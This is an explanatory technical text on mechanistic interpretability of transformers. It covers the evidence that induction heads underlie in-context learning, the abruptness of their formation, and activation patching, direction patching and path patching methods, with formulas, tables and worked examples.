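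"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents six lines of evidence and grades each one. The table gives the grades for the claim that induction heads perform the majority of in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear together in training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
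| Ablating the heads | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Heads with more abstract behaviour | none | none | plausibility |
| Known mechanism | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Similarity of small and large models | none | none | analogy |
| Overall | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its overall evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads perform some in-context learning, as causal in small models with and without MLPs, but as correlational and mechanistic in large models.

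In-context learning appears abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, loss at the 500th token is less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) lower than at the 50th. Afterwards the difference is about 0.4 nats, which means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads form in the same period, and the loss curve has a visible bump. One-layer models show none of these changes. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models get better during this period at completing "Dursleys", which has appeared earlier in the text, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" until then. A general improvement would not produce that error, so it is good evidence that induction contributes to the change.

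Olsson and colleagues warn that something else could cause both developments. At this point in training, models might learn to compose heads in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. The evidence is also coarser for the large models, because the researchers had saved only about 15 training snapshots of each.

**Architecture.** To intervene, they trained models with "smeared" keys, in which each head mixes the keys of neighbouring positions:

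$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1} .$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is near 0, the key at B comes from A, and one head can perform induction without a previous-token head. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This shows that ordinary one-layer models had failed to develop it because they lacked access to the previous token's key. In a large model, other mechanisms might still add to in-context learning or take over later.

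In small attention-only models, ablating induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because, with attention patterns frozen, the logits are nearly a sum of the heads' contributions. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, which Olsson and colleagues define as how much better a model predicts later tokens than early ones. A damaged model predicts early tokens worse, so repetition later in the text can improve its predictions more. In models with MLP layers, removing a head can also disturb neurons that depend on it, and Olsson and colleagues consider those results only suggestive. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, where testing every head would have taken a lot of compute.

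Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model meet the definition of an induction head but also do something more abstract than literal copying. One attends from each word of a translated sentence to the original-language word whose translation should come next. Another works on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These are selected examples, and the translation head scores only 0.20 for copying, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally. The examples show that induction heads can contribute to such tasks, but not how much.

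The remaining arguments rely on small models. If the weight analysis is right, induction heads must help with repeated text. The only other candidates for explaining in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only model are simple copying heads, which one-layer models also have, yet those models show little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then extrapolate to large models because the measurements look alike at every size. The main risk they identify is that larger models have room for other kinds of composed heads, which could form at the same time and matter more.

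"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports a result that weakens its extrapolation from small models to large ones. After the abrupt change, the in-context learning score is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. The score therefore can't explain why large models are better at learning tasks from examples.

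### Why the change is abrupt

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced the abrupt change in a controlled setting. They gave a two-layer attention-only model two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The labels changed randomly from sequence to sequence, so the model could find the right one only by using the earlier pairs. It first learned to pick randomly between the two labels in the sequence, which was right half the time. After a plateau, its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed, and it was equally accurate on characters that were not in its training data.

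All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. But when Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head in that layer, accuracy was still 98%, and the other seven together did about as well without it. The heads' effects add together, and the heads can replace one another, which removing one head at a time does not show. The induction heads also did not pair one-to-one with first-layer heads. The model had three previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

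When the researchers trained models with only one second-layer head, every head they tried learned the task, but more slowly. They also developed a technique called clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training, to see how one part of the circuit learns when another is already in place. They identified three parts that develop smoothly and together produce the sudden change. One copies the label to the output, a step that most earlier work had assumed was easy.

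Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, derive the abruptness mathematically for sequences from Markov chains, in which a table of probabilities gives the next symbol from the current one. They reduce the transformer to a small set of parameters, two of which dominate. One, $\delta$, sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol. The other, $\beta$, sets how strongly the second layer matches the current symbol against what the first layer stored. Near the start of training the loss is roughly

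$$L \approx L_0 - c_\delta\,\delta - c_\beta\,\beta - c\,\delta\beta .$$

Most of the benefit comes from the last term, which is zero when either parameter is zero. The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so each is almost useless without the other. Training therefore plateaus until the two small linear terms have moved both parameters far enough from zero for their product to matter.

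The linear terms come from weak regularities in the data. For example, these Markov chains return to the symbol before the current one slightly more often than chance, so attending to that symbol helps a little from the start of training. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity, $\delta$ grew quadratically rather than linearly with training time, as their theory predicts.

These theories don't yet give one law for how long the plateau lasts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that training is confined to a 19-dimensional space, and they also find that very few dimensions matter, only three of the 19. In their setting, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Gibson and colleagues' formula for ordinary next-token training is $2N/(\log N)^2$ for a context of length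 $N$. Lengthening the context from 100 to 1,000 tokens would multiply the time by 100 under the first law and by about 4 under the second. The tasks and simplified architectures differ, so each law may be correct in its own setting. Gibson and colleagues also say that their theory doesn't capture the effects of more sophisticated training algorithms.

### Other ways to learn from context

Gibson and colleagues' main experiments show that a transformer can learn from context without induction. They trained two-layer models with MLP layers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each with ten symbols, and varied the number of chains. One good strategy is to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. If B has followed A in two of three earlier cases, the model gives B a probability of about two-thirds after the next A. An induction head does this by averaging over all the earlier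 matches. The alternative is to memorise the chains during training, identify from the context which one generated the sequence, and use its probabilities.

The models memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94. Above that number they developed an induction head, but memorisation eventually replaced it if there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains and training went on long enough. The finished model may therefore no longer use an induction head that formed during the abrupt change.

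The first layer of the memorising circuit also attends to the previous symbol, but the second attention layer attends to the whole sequence and averages the information into a "task vector" that identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues took this vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. This is strong evidence that the vector carries the chain's identity and that the model uses it.

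Both strategies work better as the sequence gets longer, so neither a falling loss nor the presence of a previous-token head shows which one a model is using. Recognising a known task seems a natural way for a language model to use a few examples of translation, since it was trained on both languages. Experiments on ten-symbol chains can't show whether large models do this through similar circuits.

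Even the induction circuit in these models differed from the textbook version. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on each connection with its average and measured the effect, they found that the second attention layer took its queries, keys and values mainly from the first MLP layer. The algorithm was the same, although an induction head doesn't need an MLP layer. An analyst who multiplied only the two heads' matrices would have missed most of this circuit.

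Larger language models depend on induction heads for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but performed much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for their full-scale models, but it comes from artificial sequences with repeated patterns, where induction should matter most. In GPT-2 small, induction heads also contribute to the choice between two names. The evidence supports the claim that induction heads are a major mechanism for using repeated text, at least in models with up to a few billion parameters, but it does not establish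 that they perform most in-context learning in large models, particularly when the term means learning a task from examples.

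## Activation patching: which components matter

Activation patching replaces a component's output during a run and recomputes every later layer with the new value. It can therefore detect indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses.

### Three runs and a comparison

A patching experiment needs two prompts of equal length that differ in a chosen respect. For the sentence about Mary and John, the counterfactual prompt might repeat "Mary" instead of "John", so that the right answer becomes "John". To test one head:

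1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, putting the stored output in place of the head's own. Every later layer recomputes its output from the altered stream.
4. Compare the logits from the second and third runs.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the logit difference (LD) that the patch restores:

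$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}} .$$

LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs. If LD is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the counterfactual and −1.4 after the patch, patching the head restores 2.1 of the 7-point gap between the two prompts, or 30%. Researchers repeat this for every head, or for larger units such as the whole residual stream at one position.

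Researchers can also make the swap in the other direction, inserting counterfactual outputs into the original run. They call this "noising" and the first version "denoising", although neither requires noise.

Patching can only find components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that deal with the person, but not those that only signal that a country should come next. In the sentence about Mary and John, repeating "Mary" changes both the correct name and its position. If the first two names also swap places, the correct name still comes first and only the name itself changes.

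### Total, direct and indirect effects

The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a framework associated with Judea Pearl for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) gives an example in which changing "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" changes the next word from "she" to "he". In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied the framework to transformer language models, intervening on single neurons and heads to find out which ones carry such an effect.

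Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the counterfactual and $M(x)$ the component's output on $x$. Write $Y(x, m)$ for the logit difference when the prompt is $x$ and the component's output is $m$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)),\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)),\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x)).
\end{aligned}$$

Noising measures the indirect effect, which passes through the component. The direct effect here covers everything that bypasses the component, including paths through all the other heads, so it differs from the direct effect on the logits in direct logit attribution. Denoising measures $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x', M(x'))$, which is the direct effect minus the total effect. If the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, noising and denoising give changes of equal size, but the two effects often don't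 add up to the total because components interact.

Suppose heads A and B are active on the original prompt and inactive on the counterfactual. The logit difference is 3 when the active heads are sufficient for the task and 0 otherwise.

| | A made inactive in the original run | A restored in the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 3 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
| Both heads are necessary | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

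When either head is enough, A appears to do nothing under noising and everything under denoising. When both heads are necessary, the results reverse. The total effect is −3 in both cases, but A's direct and indirect effects are each 0 in the first case and −3 in the second.

Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. A failed denoising patch is only weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, because the model may also need a second component. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which does not follow in that case.

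Successful denoising can mislead as well. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the counterfactual prompt uses random words, restoring the neuron's activation restores the answer, because that activation already reflects both original words. Restoring only the head does not restore the answer, so denoising alone would miss the head. Noising would find both components.

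Real models also have backup heads, which resemble the case where either head is enough. When researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, another head partly takes over. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the measured effect of the ablation was only about 30% of that contribution.

### What each replacement removes

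Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace a component's output, but they remove different information. Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction on the original prompt, 4 on the counterfactual prompt, and 5 on average over the dataset. Zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 5, and resample ablation, using the counterfactual prompt, replaces it with 4.

| Method | New value | Information removed | Main risk |
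|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | everything the head writes, including its constant part | later layers may depend on the constant part |
| Mean ablation | 5 | whatever varies across the dataset | the average may be a vector that no prompt produces |
| Resample ablation | 4 | whatever differs between the two prompts | information common to both prompts stays and goes unnoticed |
| Gaussian noise on the token embeddings | unpredictable | which tokens the prompt contained, and often what kind of tokens they were | later layers receive inputs unlike any in training |

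Zero ablation changes the head's output by 6, of which 5 is the constant part, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the difference between the prompts. Gaussian noise differs from the other three because it corrupts the prompt itself. The experimenter then usually restores one component at a time from the original run. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as "causal tracing". The results depend heavily on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly weaker noise, the model can still give the right answer.

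Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show the difference on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger one. They replaced each head's output with its output on either a prompt with noise added to N or a prompt with a different number. The noise can hide that N is a number at all, while a different number changes only its value.

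| Heads changed | Chance of a number, with noise | Chance of a number, with another number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, and the table is consistent with this. For studying how the model uses the value of N, substituting another number works better than noise, because noise also picks out heads that only detect that a number is present. Studying how the model recognises numbers would require a counterfactual without a number.

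### How much the counterfactual and the metric matter

Zhang and Nanda repeated several published analyses with different corruption methods and metrics. One tested Meng and colleagues' claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, corrupting the subject with Gaussian noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", gave a much weaker peak. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

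Zhang and Nanda looked for signs that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism on the sentences about two names. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy a name normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct one. Swapping the repeated name preserved this pattern, with the roles of the names reversed. Adding noise to the repeated name left 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% when the names were swapped. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it gives a reason to prefer token replacement. Under noise, a patch may fail because the rest of the mechanism no longer works.

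The results also depend on which tokens are changed. Changing only the second occurrence of the repeated name missed most of the three main copying heads, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method tested.

Probability is a poor metric for finding heads that work against the right answer. With the repeated name swapped, the probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so no patch can reduce it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here required a reduction of about 0.027. Patching head 11.10, which lowers the correct name's logit, reduced the probability by only 0.022, so they missed the head when using probability. They did detect it using logit difference.

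Probability also responds unevenly to the same change in a logit. Adding 2 to one token's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, but from 30% to about 76%. In the factual-recall experiment with token replacement, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. The evidence that the last subject token is special therefore depends partly on the metric.

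Logit difference can also mislead. In the earlier example it was −3.5 on the counterfactual prompt and 3.5 on the original. A patch that damaged the model until it gave both names equal logits would bring the difference to 0, and so appear to restore half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference more than the other metrics, but they advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics. KL divergence is an alternative that compares the model's whole output distribution with the original one. It rises with deviations in either direction, but also with changes unrelated to the task.

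Restoring several layers together can inflate the measured effect. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may together perform a step that none performs alone, so the result describes the whole window, not the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with prompts that differ narrowly, patching large units such as the residual stream first, then heads or neurons, and finally particular paths between components. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to use. In large models, gradient approximations can reduce the compute needed for the initial search.

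### Patching a direction

A component's output may carry several kinds of information, so researchers also patch single directions within it. If $a$ is the activation in the current run, $a'$ the activation on the other prompt and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$a + (v^{\top}a' - v^{\top}a)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can succeed through a route the model does not normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second value dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

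Patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third value. But the patch leaves the third value, which carries the signal in a normal run, unchanged. Instead, it takes the difference between the inputs from the first value and transfers it to the dormant second value. Checking the size of the change would not expose the problem, because patching one direction never moves the activation further than replacing the whole vector would.

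This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train directions to carry the order of the two names. They did this at the final token, in the neurons of layer 8's MLP and in the residual stream after that layer.

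| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction has a large effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this unlikely because they found an even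 more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

They found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to a common fact-editing method that changes one layer's weights. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may include a part that is disconnected from the output in this way. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the toy network's third value, which carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

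This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length, which is how the 20% was calculated. The patching formula requires rescaling the direction to length one, and that restores the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and 40% of it without. The toy network can't show whether the test works, because it has only one output, compared with 768 for GPT-2's MLP, and so only one direction matters.

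Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of predictions on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the logit difference by almost half is a lot for one component, since three such components would change the answer. Both points are reasonable, but a low flip rate makes the direction a worse explanation and is hardly evidence against the warning.

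*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the dispute by comparing direction patches with patches of the whole activation at the same place. It notes that patching the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept, also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a direction is an illusion. The MLP case is more suspicious because patching the whole layer has almost no effect, and the small effect it has goes the wrong way. That result matters more than the success of a trained direction to an analyst who wants to know which components the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, and then checking which components write along it and which respond to it.

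## Path patching: testing one route at a time

Activation patching replaces a head's output for every later layer. If the logit difference falls, the head matters, but its output might have affected the logits directly, changed where a later head attends, or changed what that head copies. Path patching replaces the output along chosen routes and keeps the original everywhere else, so it can test whether the model uses a connection that a composition score suggests.

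### From a sender to a receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace GPT-2 small's choice between two names back from the logits. They choose one head as the sender and one or more later inputs as receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the final state of the residual stream. The original prompt is a sentence about two names, and the counterfactual is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name repeats. The test takes four forward passes:

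1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output in place of its own. Freeze all the other heads at their outputs from pass 2, but recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation. Store the value that each receiver would take in this run.
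4. Run it on the original prompt once more, with the sender working normally. Give each receiver its stored value from pass 3 and recompute everything after it. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered model.

Freezing the other heads in pass 3 cuts every route from sender to receiver that goes through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" effect here can pass through MLP layers but not through other attention heads. In pass 4 the later heads run normally to show how the changed receiver affects the output. If the receiver is the final residual stream, pass 4 only converts the stored state into logits. Unlike direct logit attribution, this result includes the effects of recomputing the MLP layers and the normalisation scale.

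To patch only a query, the experimenter stores the query vector that the receiving head computes in pass 3 and inserts it in pass 4. The head still computes its keys and values from the ordinary stream. Suppose the head's attention scores are $q$ for "Mary" and $-q$ for "John", and the sender's output makes $q$ equal to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The original attention weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. If the head adds four times the difference between these weights to the logit difference, it contributes about 3. Patching the route into the query makes both weights 0.5 and reduces that contribution to zero. Patching the route into the values would change nothing if the head's OV circuit did not respond to the sender's output.

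Wang and colleagues used this distinction to check how GPT-2 small's induction heads find their target. They patched routes into the heads' keys at the token after the first mention of the repeated name. Two senders, heads 4.11 and 2.2, had a clear effect. Both attend mainly to the previous token, as K-composition requires. Patching routes into the heads' queries at the second mention had no significant effect. On these sentences, at least, they found no sign of the pointer-arithmetic method that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2.

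When several heads are receivers, the algorithm leaves out any effect of one receiver on another, because each takes its stored value in pass 4. Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching in experiments where such interactions mattered.

### A separate input for every route

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of routes from a model's input to its output. Their running example is a network with two layers, each of which adds its result to a residual stream:

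$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

Both $f_1$ and the output use the sum $f_0(x) + x$, so changing that sum affects both. To separate the routes, the researchers copy every shared part of the computation until each route has its own input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

When all four inputs are equal, this is the original function. Changing only $x_3$ patches the route from the input through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with 1 as the original input and 0 as the counterfactual.

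| Routes that receive the counterfactual | Calculation | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(2+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 12 | 0 |
| $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ | $(0+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 4 | 8 |
| $x \to f_1$ | $(2+0)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 7 | 5 |
| Both of these | $(0+0)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 3 | 9 |
| Every route through $f_0$ | $(0+1)^2 + 0 + 1$ | 2 | 10 |

The separate effects of the two routes into $f_1$ add up to 13, but patching both together lowers the output by only 9. In the expansion $(2+1)^2 = 2^2 + 2\cdot2\cdot1 + 1^2$, the middle term, which is 4, disappears when either route receives the counterfactual, so the sum of 13 includes it twice.

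The last row is ordinary activation patching of $f_0$. Its effect of 10 is the sum of 8 through $f_1$ and 2 directly to the output. The two effects add because the last step of the network only sums its inputs.

The four-pass test also fits this scheme. It uses the counterfactual input on every route that passes through the sender and then reaches the receiver without going through another head.

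Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input for all the patched routes. Suppose three components compute the same quantity, which is always 1 or −1, and a later component averages them. With one shared counterfactual, the average is 1 or −1, as in any normal run. With three separate counterfactuals, it could be 1/3, a value the model never produces, and later layers might respond to it unusually. Sharing also saves computation, because the program can calculate a repeated part once and reuse it. This matters in deep models, where the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

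### How much a list of routes explains

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important routes for a given dataset. To test it, the researchers give the original input $x_r$ to the listed routes and the counterfactual $x_c$ to all the others. They write the result as $G_H(x_r, x_c)$. If the list includes everything that matters, the output should stay the same. Wang and colleagues instead patch a route they suspect is important and look for a change in the output.

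With $\delta$ as a measure of how far two outputs differ, the average unexplained effect is

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big],$$

where the average is over pairs of inputs. The average total effect, ATE, is the same quantity when every route receives the counterfactual. The proportion explained is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}} .$$

In the worked example, the total effect is 12, because $G(0)$ is 0. The hypothesis that $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ is unimportant leaves 8 of this unexplained, so it explains 33% of the effect. The hypothesis that only $x \to f_1$ is unimportant explains 58%, and the hypothesis that both paths are unimportant explains 25%.

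The proportion explained can also be negative if two routes oppose each other and the hypothesis includes only one of them. An example is $G(x) = x - x/2$ with an original input of 1 and a counterfactual of 5. The output rises from 0.5 to 2.5 when both routes receive the counterfactual, but to 4.5 when only the direct route does. The unexplained effect is 4 and the total effect is 2, so the proportion explained is −100%.

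Strictly, a correct hypothesis should have no unexplained effect on any input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this standard too demanding for modern networks, because researchers would have to list nearly every route or study very few inputs. The average unexplained effect can be small even when errors on rare inputs are large, so they suggest using the largest error when rare failures matter.

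For language models, $\delta$ can be the absolute change in the loss on the token that actually comes next. Routes that only move probability between other tokens then count as unimportant, which keeps the list of important routes short. But this choice can make a poor hypothesis look good. If the model is usually right and confident, running it on an unrelated text produces an enormous loss on the original next token. The total effect is then so large that almost any hypothesis explains close to 100% of it.

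### Testing the standard account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this measure to the standard account of induction. Their model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers, and they trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Like Elhage and colleagues' models, it keeps position information out of the residual stream. They identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns.

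The researchers used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out texts as test data, with other texts from the same set as counterfactuals. As a baseline, they treated every route through the two induction heads as unimportant. This changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, which is the 0% point on their scale. All routes that avoid the induction heads always received the original text, so the percentages describe only the inputs to those two heads.

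Let $i$ be the position of the current token and $j$ the position of the token to be copied. The textbook account makes three claims:

- The value at $j$ depends only on the token at $j$, which arrives directly from the embedding.
- The query at $i$ depends only on the token at $i$, which also arrives directly.
- The key at $j$ depends only on the output of head 0.0. This hypothesis let head 0.0 draw on the current token and any earlier one.

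The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and added routes where the results were poor.

| Routes called important | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook routes | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Also one token through any first-layer head | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Also other recent tokens, for queries and keys | – | – | – | 55.2% |
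| Also the token at $j$, for head 1.5's keys | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The textbook routes explained little more than a quarter of the effect. The separate tests also overlap, like the two routes into $f_1$. The separate tests leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained, for a total of about 134%, while the joint test leaves about 72%.

**The current token.** Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. To that extent, their output is a linear transformation of the token there, after normalisation. An induction head can learn to use this second copy of the token along with the embedding. The researchers added the eight routes from the token at $i$ through each first-layer head to the query, and did the same for the value at $j$. For the key, they let the token at $j-1$ pass through any first-layer head and dropped the tokens before it. The proportion explained rose by more than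 20 percentage points for queries and values, but by only 2.5 for keys. Adding routes usually raises this proportion, so the small gain for keys suggested that the dropped tokens had been useful.

**Recent tokens.** Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other first-layer heads, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent ones. The induction heads might therefore match a longer phrase. In "A1 A2 B ... A1 A2", for example, they would attend to B because both A1 and A2 came just before it. The researchers added routes from recent tokens to the queries and keys, and found that three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. Adding these routes raised the proportion explained from 52.5% to 59.5% for queries and keys together, and from 48.6% to 55.2% for the whole hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues' corrected composition scores had pointed to a similar head.

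The hypothesis now contained every route that induction should need, but it still missed almost half of the effect. To find out where, the researchers patched head 1.5's unlisted routes on individual texts and measured how much the loss rose or fell at each token, a method they call path patching attribution. In a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model tended to do worse on repeated tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport", even where the preceding words did not match. It did better on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival", where induction misleads the original model into predicting "Folk" because the article mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival" earlier.

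Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 also follows a cruder rule they call parroting, in which any token that has appeared is more likely to appear again. The head could implement this rule by attending to tokens in proportion to how often they tend to recur, whatever the current token is, and copying them. Its attention patterns fit this account, since it attends to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" from many positions.

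Two subsets of the data supported the distinction. On tokens chosen because induction is helpful there, the hypothesis left 0.219 of a total effect of 0.907 unexplained. On less common tokens that had occurred earlier in the text, it left 0.777 of 1.444 unexplained, so it was much worse at explaining repetition in general. These totals use a different baseline from the 0.702 behind the percentages in the table.

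For parroting, head 1.5 needs information about the token at position $j$ when it computes how strongly to attend there. In the textbook account, the head's keys depend on the token before $j$, so no route carries this information. Adding routes from the token at $j$ to head 1.5's keys, both directly and through the first layer, raised the proportion of the effect explained to 73.5%. The attention patterns support the same interpretation. More than a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and the researchers acknowledge that these heads may also do other things.

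### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests which routes matter but not what information they carry. If the route from head 0.0 to the induction heads' keys is on the list, everything head 0.0 writes passes along it unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general method that also tests claims about content.

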